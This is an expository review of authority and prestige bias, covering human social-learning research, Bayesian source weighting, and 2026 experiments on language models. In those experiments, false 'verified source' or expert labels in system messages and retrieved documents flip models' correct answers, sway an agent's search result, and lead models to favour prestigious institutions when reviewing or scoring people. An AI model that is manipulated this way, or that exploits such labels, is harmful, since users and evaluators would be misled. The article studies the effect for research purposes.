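# Deference to Prestigious Sources among Language Models, and What It Means for Trust between AI Systems

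## Prestige, credibility and language models: the background

A language model is a program that reads text and writes a reply; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. A model shows deference when it becomes more likely to endorse a claim because of the name attached to it. For example, Qwen3.5-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, correctly answers that Ophelia is a moon of Uranus. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) put a made-up line before the same question, saying that according to "the verified source" the answer is Saturn. The line named no astronomer and gave no evidence, but the model then answered that Ophelia is a moon of Saturn.

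The wording of the line matters. Kumar and Chopra asked the same model in which century Louis IV and Louis V ruled France, and the model correctly gave the 10th. It kept to that answer when a note said flatly that the answer was the 11th, when the note said that "one source" suggested the 11th, and when the note said that the 11th was "strongly suggested". Only the note that invoked a verified source moved it. On this question, then, a bare false claim did nothing and a source label, the words that say who made a claim, did everything. (The experimenters picked the item as an illustration, so it cannot show how often this happens.)

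Most AI papers call this shift authority bias. "Bias" here means a systematic preference, which need not be an error. Sources that somebody has verified are usually right, and a reader who ignored them all would know less. The problem is misplaced deference, which means deferring more than the source's reliability on the question justifies. Reliability is the probability that the source's statement on that kind of question is true, and probability theory gives a formula for how much a given reliability should change a reader's belief. People faced this problem long before language models existed, and anthropologists have a theory of how they handle it.

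### Why people copy the respected

*The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) starts from the difficulty of learning alone. Working out for oneself how to hunt, or which plants heal, is slow and sometimes dangerous. Copying somebody who already knows is quicker and safer, provided the learner picks the right person, but that person is hard to identify. Large game is scattered and luck plays a part, so even the best hunter in a group can go a long while without a big kill. A novice would have to keep count for a very long time to rank the hunters by results.

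Chellappoo (2020), in *Rethinking prestige bias*, reconstructs the rest of the argument before criticising it. Suppose that some people can nevertheless rank others roughly by skill, and that they gain by copying the best. Close copying needs access, because the novice has to stand near the hunter and watch, and the hunter can refuse. So learners offer respect, help and favours in exchange for access, and whoever has the most would-be pupils receives the most. A newcomer can then copy the person others defer to, without measuring anybody's skill. This is prestige bias, the tendency to learn from people whom others respect, attend to or copy.

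The shortcut works only if someone earlier in the chain looked at results. If nobody did, even a large crowd around the hunter carries no information.

Dominance is the other route to high rank, and it works through fear. Brand and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, explain that a dominant person gets deference by threat, while a prestigious person gets it freely from people who want to learn. Followers avoid dominant people and seek out prestigious ones. The evidence for this distinction is mostly behavioural. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026), a review of the brain research, reports that almost no imaging study separates freely given deference from rank in general.

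Success bias, the tendency to learn from people whose results are visibly good, is easily confused with prestige bias. A child shows success bias by copying a footballer after watching her score several goals, and prestige bias by copying her because the older players crowd round her. Henrich and Gil-White treat prestige as the second-best guide, useful when results are hidden or hard to check, and one that people should drop once they can see the results themselves.

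*Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) sorts the signs of prestige into two kinds. First-order cues, such as age, a confident manner, a doctor's title, an Oxford degree or a suit, belong to the person. They are quick to read, but a confident manner is easy to fake, and their value depends on the audience (a suit earns little respect in a punk club). Second-order cues lie in how other learners behave toward the person, such as whether they watch, copy or go out of their way to help them. Jiménez and Mesoudi consider these much harder to fake, since many people would have to cooperate, and they change as people's opinions change. The two kinds differ enough that *Formalising prestige bias* (Nakata, Masumi and Toya, 2024) models the spread of behaviour separately for each.

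### Two experiments with a quiz

Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, tested whether people use prestige only when they should according to the theory. They recruited 269 people online, in 30 groups of up to ten, and gave them 100 two-choice questions on geography, art history, recognising languages and guessing which of two things weighs more. On any question, players could press an "Ask Someone Else" button to copy another group member's answer. A correct answer earned a point whether or not it was copied, and a score above 85% earned a $20 bonus. Players did not find out during the game which answers were right.

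The researchers did not invent anyone's prestige. A player's prestige was simply the number of times the others had copied that player in the first 40 questions. What varied was the information behind the copying:

| Condition | What copiers saw in questions 1–40 | What copiers could ask to see in questions 41–100 | What they chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Random player numbers | Player numbers, or times copied | No clear preference |
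| Prestige | Scores so far | Player numbers, or times copied | Times copied |
| Success | Scores so far | First-round scores, or times copied | Scores |

The theory predicts this pattern. In the prestige condition, players relied on the copy counts, which were informative because earlier copiers had seen scores and had nearly always copied the top scorer. In the success condition, players could see the scores directly and lost interest in the counts.

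The control result is less certain than the table suggests. On a scale where zero means no preference, the estimate was 1.57 in favor of the copy counts (89% interval −0.22 to 3.45), so some players may well have trusted a popularity figure that measured nothing. Prestige did not clearly improve scores either. The averages were 69.7% in the prestige condition, 69.5% in the success condition and 66.9% in the control, differences too small to distinguish from chance. One reason is that players copied little, and 68 of the 225 who finished never copied at all. The three best players in the experiment all happened to be in control groups, where nobody could see a score, and their companions copied them two, three and five times.

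Henrich and Gil-White gave both answers to the question of whether a reputation earned on one subject carries over to another. They wrote that a fine hockey player gets no special deference from someone who does not care about hockey, but also that prestigious people have influence well beyond their expertise. Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021) tested the question in *Trusting the experts*, using the same quiz and 397 new players. For the first 60 questions, copiers saw each person's score on the current topic. For the last 40, they had to choose between two kinds of information, and different groups chose from different pairs.

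Players preferred copy counts from the current topic, followed by counts from all topics together, counts from a single unrelated topic, and finally a random player number. Choosing the unrelated topic over a random number was sensible, since people who did well on one topic tended to do well on others (correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.55). The preference for the current topic is harder to justify in every case. In geography, a player's overall first-round score predicted their second-round result better than their first-round geography score did (0.59 against 0.47), though players had no way of knowing this.

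The participants had also just played all four topics. Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan suspect that people distinguish less finely between fields they do not know, so someone who knows no science might trust a biologist on physics because biologists and physicists are both "scientists".

### How often do people really do this?

Jiménez and Mesoudi describe the evidence from outside the quiz as "mixed support". Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, men with a reputation as good hunters aimed better, pulled stronger bows and knew more animal calls. Among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, one study found no link between a man's standing and his knowledge of medicinal plants, but it had asked villagers to list "important" men, so those listed were mostly office-holders. *By Reverence, Not Fear* (Lenfesty and Morgan, 2019) reports that young children in one experiment were twice as likely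 to copy an adult whom bystanders watched as one whom bystanders ignored. A later experiment tested whether children copy pointless steps in opening a puzzle box, and found that they did so equally for watched and ignored adults.

Two of the studies that Jiménez and Mesoudi review are especially close to the experiments on language models, because they kept the content fixed and changed only the name. In one, people liked a quotation no better when it was attributed to Vincent van Gogh than when it was attributed to an invented Winston Perkins. In the other, people looked at portraits with or without being told that they belonged to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Laypeople mostly went by how attractive the faces were, while the museum's name swayed the art experts. Expertise does not seem to guarantee that people will ignore a label, and it may even teach them which labels to care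 about.

Chellappoo objects to more than the patchy data. She notes that laboratory studies often define prestige as the number of people watching somebody, which the theory treats as a cue of prestige but which differs from what most people mean by the word. Few of the many people who revere Stephen Hawking try to copy him. Fans copy Kylie Jenner's make-up but not her business practices, the opposite of what we would expect if copying evolved to capture the causes of success.

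Her main worry is that "prestige bias" may add nothing to an ordinary account of people pursuing their goals. If people consult prestige only when it is informative, and drop it when something better turns up, both accounts predict the same behaviour. To explain anything more, the bias has to show up where it does not help, for instance when people follow the prestigious even though prestige no longer indicates skill. The 2020 quiz, published a few months after her article, does not settle the point, because its players did what the theory predicts but also what any sensible person with $20 at stake would do.

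Her test also applies to language models. A model that follows a source label might be making reasonable use of evidence, or it might be following the label regardless of how informative it is. One wrong answer about Ophelia is consistent with both explanations. An experimenter has to vary how reliable the source is, or how much the model already knows, and check whether the model's deference changes.

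### Source credibility

Psychologists had by then been studying how a source's credibility affects persuasion for half a century. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. Some students were told that an article on atomic submarines came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper Pravda. More readers moved toward the article's position when they trusted the source. A month later the gap had largely closed, apparently because readers remembered the content but no longer connected it with its source. Hovland and his colleagues later split credibility into expertise (whether the source is in a position to know the truth) and trustworthiness (whether the source will tell it). A chemist paid to sell a product, for example, may know exactly what is in it but not tell the truth about it. Chanthika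 Pornpitakpan's 2004 review of five decades of this research found that credible sources usually persuade more, with exceptions that depend on the audience and the message. Experiments on language models mostly reuse Hovland and Weiss's design, attributing the same claim to different sources.

### Where source labels reach a language model

In pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, the model's internal numbers, called weights, are adjusted so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text. That text is full of source labels, such as officials' names in news stories, citations in scientific papers, and vote counts on forum posts. To predict it well, the model has to learn what writers tend to put after "doctors say" and after "my cousin says", and it learns this whether or not the doctors were right.

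Developers then train the model further, on preferences and on tasks. In preference training, people or other models compare two answers, and the training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Task training rewards results that a program can check, such as a correct sum or working code. Source labels can influence both kinds of training. A hurried rater may favour the answer that cites a journal, and if the documents supplied with a task usually contain the right answer, a model that follows them will earn more reward.

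After training, a model gets its information about a particular case from the prompt, which is all the text it receives before it replies. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) shows how little information a source label can contain. One of its prompts asks how long a car will take to reach the foot of a tower, given how the angle of view to the top has changed. Simple trigonometry gives 5(√3 + 1) minutes, which is option A. The question is followed by a hint that a person who is "Professor" thinks the answer is B. The hint includes neither the professor's working nor their field.

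A model reading that hint has less to go on than the quiz players, who could sometimes look up a score. The prompt usually contains no track record for the professor, so the model has only the label and whatever it learned to associate with that label in pretraining. Second-order cues are no longer a safeguard either, because real admirers are hard to gather but "cited four thousand times" is as easy to type into a prompt as "professor".

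A prompt has several parts, and any of them can contain a label. The company that runs a service writes a system message with standing instructions. The user writes the next part and may claim authority there, as in Kumar and Chopra's comparison case, where the user claims to be a domain expert. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user it is talking to, differs from deference to an outside source, though the two can look alike. Many services also search a document collection or the web and paste what they find into the prompt, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Those passages come with a site's name, an author, and perhaps a claim that somebody has checked the facts. Kumar and Chopra placed their false endorsement in a system message, in a block formatted as a retrieved document, and in a plain note.

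Developers train models to rank instructions by source, so that a web page cannot overrule the system message. Kumar and Chopra point out that a model trained this way may disregard a document's order to abandon its task but still treat the document's false claims as true.

The gap matters more when a language model is used as an agent, meaning it is set up to pursue a goal by using tools or sending messages. An agent might search the web, read the results, write to a museum and book tickets. Kumar and Chopra give the example of an agent that has a museum's closing time right, runs a search to make sure, and finds a page with a different time marked as verified. If the agent switches to that time, a step meant to catch errors has introduced one, even though the search tool worked perfectly. In a multi-agent system, several agents read one another's output, often under names or roles such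 as "senior reviewer". These labels describe other models, and whoever set up the system wrote them.

Deference could also affect model judges, which are language models used to score pieces of work or choose between them. Researchers and companies use them because human graders are slow and expensive. Kumar and Chopra used one to decide whether a reply had corrected a false assumption in a question. The judge's prompt labelled the text an assistant's response without naming the model that had produced it. The prompt also included a passage headed "Correct information", which the judge could not check and had strong reason to accept.

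## How much weight a source deserves

Bayes' rule determines how far a reader should move toward a source's answer, based on how sure the reader already was and how often the source is right.

### One source

Suppose a reader is 80% confident that Ophelia orbits Uranus and not Saturn, the only other possible answer. An astronomy blog that gets 90% of such questions right says Saturn. Over 1,000 two-answer questions on which the reader is equally confident, the reader is right on 800, and the blog wrongly contradicts 10% of those, or 80. The reader is wrong on the other 200, and the blog correctly contradicts 90% of those, or 180. The blog therefore contradicts the reader 260 times, and the reader is right in only 80 of those cases, about 31%, so the reader should switch to Saturn.

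In general, if a reader has confidence c in answer A, and a source of reliability r asserts B, then

new confidence in A = c(1 − r) / [c(1 − r) + (1 − c)r]

The numerator, c(1 − r), is the probability that A is true and the source is wrong. The other term in the denominator, (1 − c)r, is the probability that B is true and the source is right. Switching makes sense when the first is smaller than the second, which simplifies to c < r. The reader should therefore switch only if the source's reliability exceeds the reader's confidence in A.

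A blog that is right 70% of the time does not meet that bar, so the reader should stay with Uranus but lower their confidence from 0.80 to 0.63. At r = 0.5 the blog is no better than a coin toss, and the reader's confidence should not change. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi asks why anyone should assume that an expert's judgment is evidence at all. On a two-answer question, it is evidence for the expert's answer if r is above 0.5, and somebody has to check the expert's results to find that out.

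Many tests of language models offer more than two answers. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives the general rule, which also depends on how likely the source is to name B when it is wrong. With four options, the condition r > c still holds if the reader's doubt and the source's mistakes are both spread evenly over the alternatives. If all of the reader's remaining 20% is on B, however, a source needs a reliability of only about 0.57 to justify switching, while its mistakes stay evenly spread. If its mistakes also all land on B, the required reliability returns to 0.8. This matters for experiments that use tempting wrong answers. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), for example, used the wrong option that another language model rated most plausible.

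Kawada and Kellis also measured how much weight a model gives its earlier preference between answers after it sees someone else's answer. Under Bayes' rule, expressed in log-odds, the earlier preference keeps its full weight of 1 and the new evidence is added to it. In arithmetic tests on nine models, the weight was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave their own earlier judgment too little weight.

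### When two sources are really one

Suppose a quiz site that is also right 70% of the time gives the answer as Saturn too. Confidence of 0.8 in Uranus means odds of 4 to 1, and each independent report of Saturn from a 70% source divides those odds by 7/3. The blog lowers them to 12 to 7, which is the 0.63 from before. The quiz site lowers them to 36 to 49, or 0.42, so the reader should now switch to Saturn.

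But if the quiz site copied the blog, it would have repeated the blog's answer whether or not that answer was true. Its agreement is therefore no extra evidence, and confidence should stay at 0.63. A reader who treats the copy as an independent opinion counts the blog twice, which changes the answer in this case.

| Who says Saturn | Confidence in Uranus | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.80 | Uranus |
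| One source, right 90% of the time | 0.31 | Saturn |
| One source, right 70% of the time | 0.63 | Uranus |
| Two independent sources, each right 70% of the time | 0.42 | Saturn |
| The same two, but one copies the other half the time | 0.57 | Uranus |
| The same two, but one always copies the other | 0.63 | Uranus |

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. He proves more generally that once we know the guru's opinion, a follower's agreement adds evidence only if the follower is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. A follower who agrees 80% of the time in both cases adds none, even though the copying is imperfect. But a colleague who hears the guru's reasons, checks them for mistakes and finds none does add evidence, because she might have found one.

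In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that the principle behind this argument is not true in general and that the proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. People may also choose their gurus well. If they follow only those with good results, the number of followers is evidence about the guru, much as the copy counts in the quiz experiments were informative when earlier copiers had seen the scores.

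Some language models can discount related reports when told how closely the reports are related. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave four commercial models 2,976 puzzles in which two sources each made three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact. Every report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt stated in numbers how closely the reports from one source were related. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth three independent reports if their errors were unrelated, 1.70 or 1.27 at two intermediate levels of correlation, and one if they were copies. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to these values, but Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, treated three copies as worth about 2.9 reports.

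A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. This helped Haiku when the reports were copies. When the reports' errors were independent, the instruction made Haiku, Opus and Sol less accurate, because following it meant discarding real evidence.

Ordinary prompts don't state how strongly sources are correlated. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, a 2026 paper on model judges reading copied news reports, the small model phi4 accepted 21% of claims after a single report, 62% after three copies from one outlet and 90% after three copies from three outlets. Using different outlets made the copies more persuasive without adding any evidence. Gemini Pro made the opposite error, giving copies less weight than a single report when they should count the same. It accepted 64% of claims after a single report but rejected every claim when a note explained that the three copies had one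 source.

### Judging the source

The calculations so far take r as given, but a reader usually has to estimate it. *Expert authority and ad verecundiam arguments* (2010) sets out the philosopher Douglas Walton's checklist for appeals to expert opinion. The checklist covers how credible the expert is, whether the claim falls within the expert's field, what the expert actually said, whether the expert is personally trustworthy, whether other experts agree, and what evidence there is.

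A checklist does not tell anyone how to combine the answers. *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) turns a scheme of this kind into a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of uncertain quantities with probabilities for how each affects the others. The network centres on Hovland's two parts of credibility, expertise and trustworthiness. Suppose the chemist who is paid to sell a product knows the right answer 90% of the time, but one time in five says the opposite of what she believes. She is right when she knows the answer and reports it honestly, or when she is mistaken and lies, so her reliability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If she were always honest, her word would justify switching from an opposing answer held with 80% confidence, but at 0.74 it does not. In two experiments, the network's predictions broadly matched people's ratings of how convincing an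 expert's claim was.

A reader who knows nothing about a source can still learn something from what it says. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) explains a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in which a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. If the reader thinks there is a 40% chance that the blog is perfectly reliable, and that otherwise it tosses a coin, its overall reliability is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. When it says Saturn, confidence in Uranus therefore drops to 0.63, as before. The reader's trust in the blog also drops, from 0.40 to 0.21, because it has said something that seemed unlikely. If another independent source says Saturn, trust in the blog recovers to 0.33, and after a third it reaches 0.43, slightly above its starting value.

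Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested this U-shape on people. Participants lost trust in a source that made an unlikely claim and regained it as other sources agreed. When they learned that the sources came from the same school of thought, their trust fell again, as it should.

The reader is judging the source by beliefs that may be wrong. If Ophelia did orbit Saturn, the blog would have lost half its credibility for telling the truth. Merdes and colleagues contrast this with checking a source's past predictions against what happened. They argue from simulations that neither the Bovens and Hartmann model nor a rival that allows for systematic liars solves the basic problem of how trust in testimony gets started.

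Goldman considers a reader with even less information, a novice who has no usable opinion of the subject and hears two experts disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records. The arguments are of limited use because the novice cannot check most of their premises, but an expert who answers every objection while her opponent answers none is probably better informed. Credentials are a form of agreement by other experts, so the guru problem applies to them as well. Bias is often easier to spot. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

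He thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice cannot calculate whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that novices have little hope of settling the experts' dispute themselves, but doubts that they will reliably do better by judging the experts instead.

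A reader who can check a claim doesn't need to weigh its source. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) distinguishes verification, as with a mathematical proof, from testimony, which the reader has to take on trust. A reader who can follow a proof is right to ignore the author's name, but ignoring it with testimony means ignoring evidence. The professor's hint about the car and the tower is testimony, because the professor gives no working, but the model can check it by doing the trigonometry. If we treat the choice as one between A and B, and the trigonometry leaves the model 99% sure of A, it should accept the professor's hint of B only if the professor is right more than 99% of the time.

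### What a good experiment varies

An experiment on deference needs to vary whether the claim is true, how reliable the source is, and how confident the model was beforehand. It also needs to vary the source's label while keeping everything else the same.

If every endorsement in a test is false, a model that ignores all sources gets a perfect score. Shapira and colleagues avoided this by also endorsing the right answer to questions that a model had first got wrong. Claude Opus 5 looked much less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, adopting the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78%. But it adopted trustworthy sources' answers only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Mammen and colleagues also tested both correct and incorrect endorsements.

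Shapira and colleagues told four models what percentage of earlier questions a source had answered correctly. The models rightly followed the source more often as that percentage rose, but real sources rarely come with such a figure. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, the newest from the GPT-5 generation, on numerical claims attributed to 132 real news sites. The accuracy of the claims varied independently of the sites' reliability. Each model answered before and after seeing a claim, and the size of the change in its answer had almost nothing to do with the site's reliability. The site's popularity mattered about twice as much, though that effect was also weak.

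An experiment can also make the source right or wrong at random, as *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) does. This isolates the effect of the label, but a model then can't learn which sources deserve trust.

Prior confidence is hard to measure because a model's first answer, or even its first probability, may be a poor guide to how easily it will change its mind. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen twenty in forty may both put the chance of heads at 50%, but the next toss should change the first person's estimate much more. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models the results of 64 tosses and then added new ones. When the prompt listed the original tosses one by one, they carried as much weight as 20 to 53 new tosses, depending on the model. When it gave only the totals, the range was 9 to 151.

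Jhang (2026) tested the label alone in *Hearsay or Fact?* by introducing the same sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 setups, "Someone said that" moved the models' probabilities less, by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points. Jhang does not say whether the models moved too much or too little, because the dataset gives only the direction in which each sentence should move them.

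*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem with a game in which a reporter describes a chip drawn from one of two urns. The probabilities are known, so the change in a model's belief shows how reliable it takes the reporter to be. An experimenter can do the same with Ophelia. If a model's probability for Saturn rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the odds have grown sixfold, which would be right for a source with a reliability of 6/7, or about 0.86. The experimenter can then compare that figure with the source's actual record.

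### Why a high flip rate is not enough

In seven of the eight models Kumar and Chopra tested, a single note from a "verified source" changed 45% to 88% of initially correct answers to the wrong answer the source endorsed. This does not by itself show that the models were irrational, because they had no access to the answer key or to the fact that the experimenters had attached the label only to false claims. Shapira and colleagues argue that we should judge a change of mind by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct.

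Suppose that notes marked "verified" are right 95% of the time, and that a model correctly answers 100 two-choice questions, 60 of them with 90% confidence and 40 with 99%. Under Bayes' rule, if a verified note contradicts its answer, the model should switch on the 60 questions and keep its answer on the other 40. If researchers give it a verified note supporting the wrong answer on every question, this perfectly rational model will have a flip rate of 60%.

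Another model could have the same flip rate but be badly miscalibrated, because it switches as often when it is 99% sure as when it is 90% sure. The "verified" label may also be less reliable than it appears. If one note in five is a forgery with a false answer, and the rest are right 95% of the time, notes with the label are right only 76% of the time, and the model should not have switched on any of the 100 questions.

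## Do models change their answers when a respected source is named?

Models do change their answers when a respected source is named, and in most tests the change grows with the source's rank. Mammen and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters on four sets of exam questions, one in algebra, one in law and two in medicine. Each question appeared nine times, once on its own, four times with a hint endorsing the right answer and four times with a hint endorsing a wrong one. Each hint was a single line without an argument, and only the rank of the person named varied. In medicine, the ranks ran from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician.

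The clearest results came from a small model in the DeepSeek-R1 family on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Without a hint, the model answered 54.3% of them correctly.

| Who gave the hint | Change in accuracy when the hint was right | Change in accuracy when the hint was wrong | Answers that changed after a wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points | 20% |
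| Third-year medical student | −4.9 points | −3.3 points | 20% |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 points | −9.3 points | 24% |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 points | −35.6 points | 61% |

The model scored 92.4% when a physician's hint gave the right answer and 18.7% when it gave a wrong one, which is worse than guessing among four options. The physician's wrong hints also made the model more confident. Mammen and colleagues measured this using entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over the options and low when it concentrates on one. A physician's wrong hint lowered entropy by 0.261, while a first-year student's raised it by 0.131.

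Whether this is too much deference depends on how often physicians are right. On these figures, deferring to physicians improves a model's accuracy overall as long as they are right at least about half the time. Board-certified physicians should be right that often on medical exam questions, so the model was right, on average, to defer to them. Its response to first-year students is harder to defend, because their hints lowered its accuracy even when the hints were correct. It seems to have rejected some correct answers because a beginner had endorsed them, and two of Google's Gemma models did the same.

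Average results don't show whether a model kept the answers it had good reason to be sure of. The researchers read each answer from the probabilities of the option letters before the model had written anything, so the four reasoning models among the 11 couldn't work through the problem in writing first, as they normally do. In algebra, the models' unaided accuracy was only 18% to 36%, so they had good reason to defer to a professor. Qwen-2.5-14B scored higher with a professor's wrong hint than with no hint (41% against 30%), which suggests that the unaided scores partly reflect the layout of the prompt.

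Mammen and colleagues could also weaken the effect by changing the models' internal activations. When they subtracted a direction that separates expert-sounding from beginner-sounding writing, the models' accuracy when given wrong hints attributed to physicians moved back toward its level without hints.

### Choosing between sources

In these tests, as in Kumar and Chopra's with the "verified source", the model's answer depends on both the label and what the model learned in training. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, removed the influence of training by inventing the facts. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables about a fictional person, building or event. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose which value was correct. Each table was attributed to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or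 social media account (such as @GrantedMortal7505). The researchers compared each model's probabilities with and without the names, so any shift had to come from the names.

All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". Overall, they preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts, and 11 of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. An academic title made little difference, which is reasonable because a doctorate doesn't make someone more likely to know a stranger's date of birth. The overall order is also reasonable, since a reader with no other evidence should believe a civil registry over an anonymous account.

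Repetition overturned this order. Schuster and colleagues showed models a government agency's table and a conflicting table from a social media account, then repeated the account's table under the same name. Every model then favoured the account, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. The shift was 34 points when each copy carried a different account's name, but only 6 points when a single copy carried both names, and in that case the models still favoured the government agency.

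Most of the shift came from the repeated text alone, rather than from the agreement of a second account, which might have counted as evidence. Telling models to ignore repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original order. In one small model, further training combined with a prompt about credibility cut the effect by nearly four-fifths.

Real sources have reputations that a model may have picked up in training. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models, including GPT-4.1-Mini, pairs of articles with the same meaning but different publishers' names, and asked which was better. They did the same with products and online shops. Several models consistently favoured some names, and larger models usually did so more strongly.

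Much of the effect of naming a source depended sensibly on the subject. A paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of comparisons when the papers were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision. The electronics chain Best Buy won 97% for electronics and 51% for groceries. The quiz players similarly preferred copy counts from the current topic.

Other results look more like reactions to particular words. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it was identified by name, but only 53% of the time when it was identified by its X handle, @apfactcheck. Models often treated an outlet differently depending on whether its age was given in years or as the year it was "established". Some models preferred outlets with more followers, and others preferred outlets with fewer. Models were consistent only about the h5-index, a measure of how often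 other papers cite a journal's recent articles.

A model's answer about which sources it trusts does not reliably predict which ones it will follow. Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated preferences with their behaviour in 195 cases, and in 38 of them the two were opposite.

Khan and colleagues also tested models on real news about 3,855 events. For each event, a model chose among a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article from the news website AllSides. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and when the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices largely followed the names. Models chose right-leaning articles more often when those articles carried a centrist or left-leaning outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

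An outlet's name can be informative here, because a news report is testimony and some outlets are more accurate than others. But the experiment did not measure the outlets' accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the models favoured the more accurate ones. The paired articles are a somewhat clearer case of models relying too much on the name, because both versions of a story make the same claims and the name can't make one truer. However, the researchers asked which story had the higher journalistic standards, which gave the models some reason to consider the publisher.

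### The same work under different names

Peer review is a stricter test, because the reviewer can read the whole work. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, act as editor and reviewer for ten articles from the science journal *PNAS*. They replaced the real authors with invented ones from Harvard, Stanford or two nearby public universities with no national ranking. They also altered the titles and abstracts, because the model had recognised who wrote six of the ten papers.

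The 402,500 responses were enough to detect very small differences, and the effects found were small. An unranked university lowered the editor's quality score by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by about 0.6%. It raised the share of recommendations to reject from 6.7% to 7.2%, a change that was barely statistically significant. Naming any author and university had a larger effect, lowering that share by 1.7 percentage points compared with anonymous manuscripts. Gender and race changed the average scores by 0.3% or less, although women fared worse relative to men at the unranked universities than at Harvard and Stanford. All ten papers had already passed review at a leading journal, so few were close enough to rejection for a small effect to change the recommendation.

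Howell and colleagues call the penalty a bias because the text is identical, so the university's name adds no information about it. That is true for anyone who knows that the experimenters assigned the universities at random, but the model did not know this. A reviewer also has to take some of a real manuscript on trust, such as the claim that the authors ran the experiment as described, and the university's name might be weak evidence for that claim.

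Their evidence about what the model associates with prestigious universities is harder to rebut. They asked a related model, GPT-4.1-nano, to invent 8,000 CVs. It gave tenure far more often to academics at prestigious universities, although tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive ones. A model that relies on such associations will misjudge people even if prestige is sometimes informative.

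People show a similar preference. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at an economics journal in which hiding authors' identities reduced acceptances for those from top universities. Howell and colleagues did not have people review the same ten papers, so we can't tell from their data whether the model's preference is stronger or weaker than people's. They also cite an audit of nine models reviewing machine-learning papers, which found that the models favoured highly ranked institutions.

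Models show the same preference when they score people. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to rate job, loan and grant applicants out of ten. Applicants with otherwise identical records scored 0.30 points higher if they came from MIT than if they came from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador (95% interval 0.18 to 0.42). Changing the applicant's name from John Smith to Juan Carlos Rodriguez or Omar Al-Hassan made no clear difference. Both teams suggest that developers have trained models not to discriminate by ethnicity but have not done the same for institutions, though neither tested this explanation.

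MIT and Guayaquil differ in country as well as prestige, so Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache ran another experiment that added a prestigious Mexican university and a little-known American one. Prestige had an effect of 0.19 points, and being in a developed country had an effect of 0.13. The effect of prestige was largest for business loans, at 0.28 points, where it is hard to see why a university's ranking should matter.

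An article in *Nature* raised an applicant's score by 1.94 points compared with an article in a little-known journal, while MIT raised it by only 0.34 points compared with Guayaquil in the same experiment. Leyva-Vázquez edits the little-known journal, and a comparison with a different journal might give a different figure. Because *Nature* is selective, an article there gives an evaluator some information about research they have not read, so a large effect is not necessarily a mistake.

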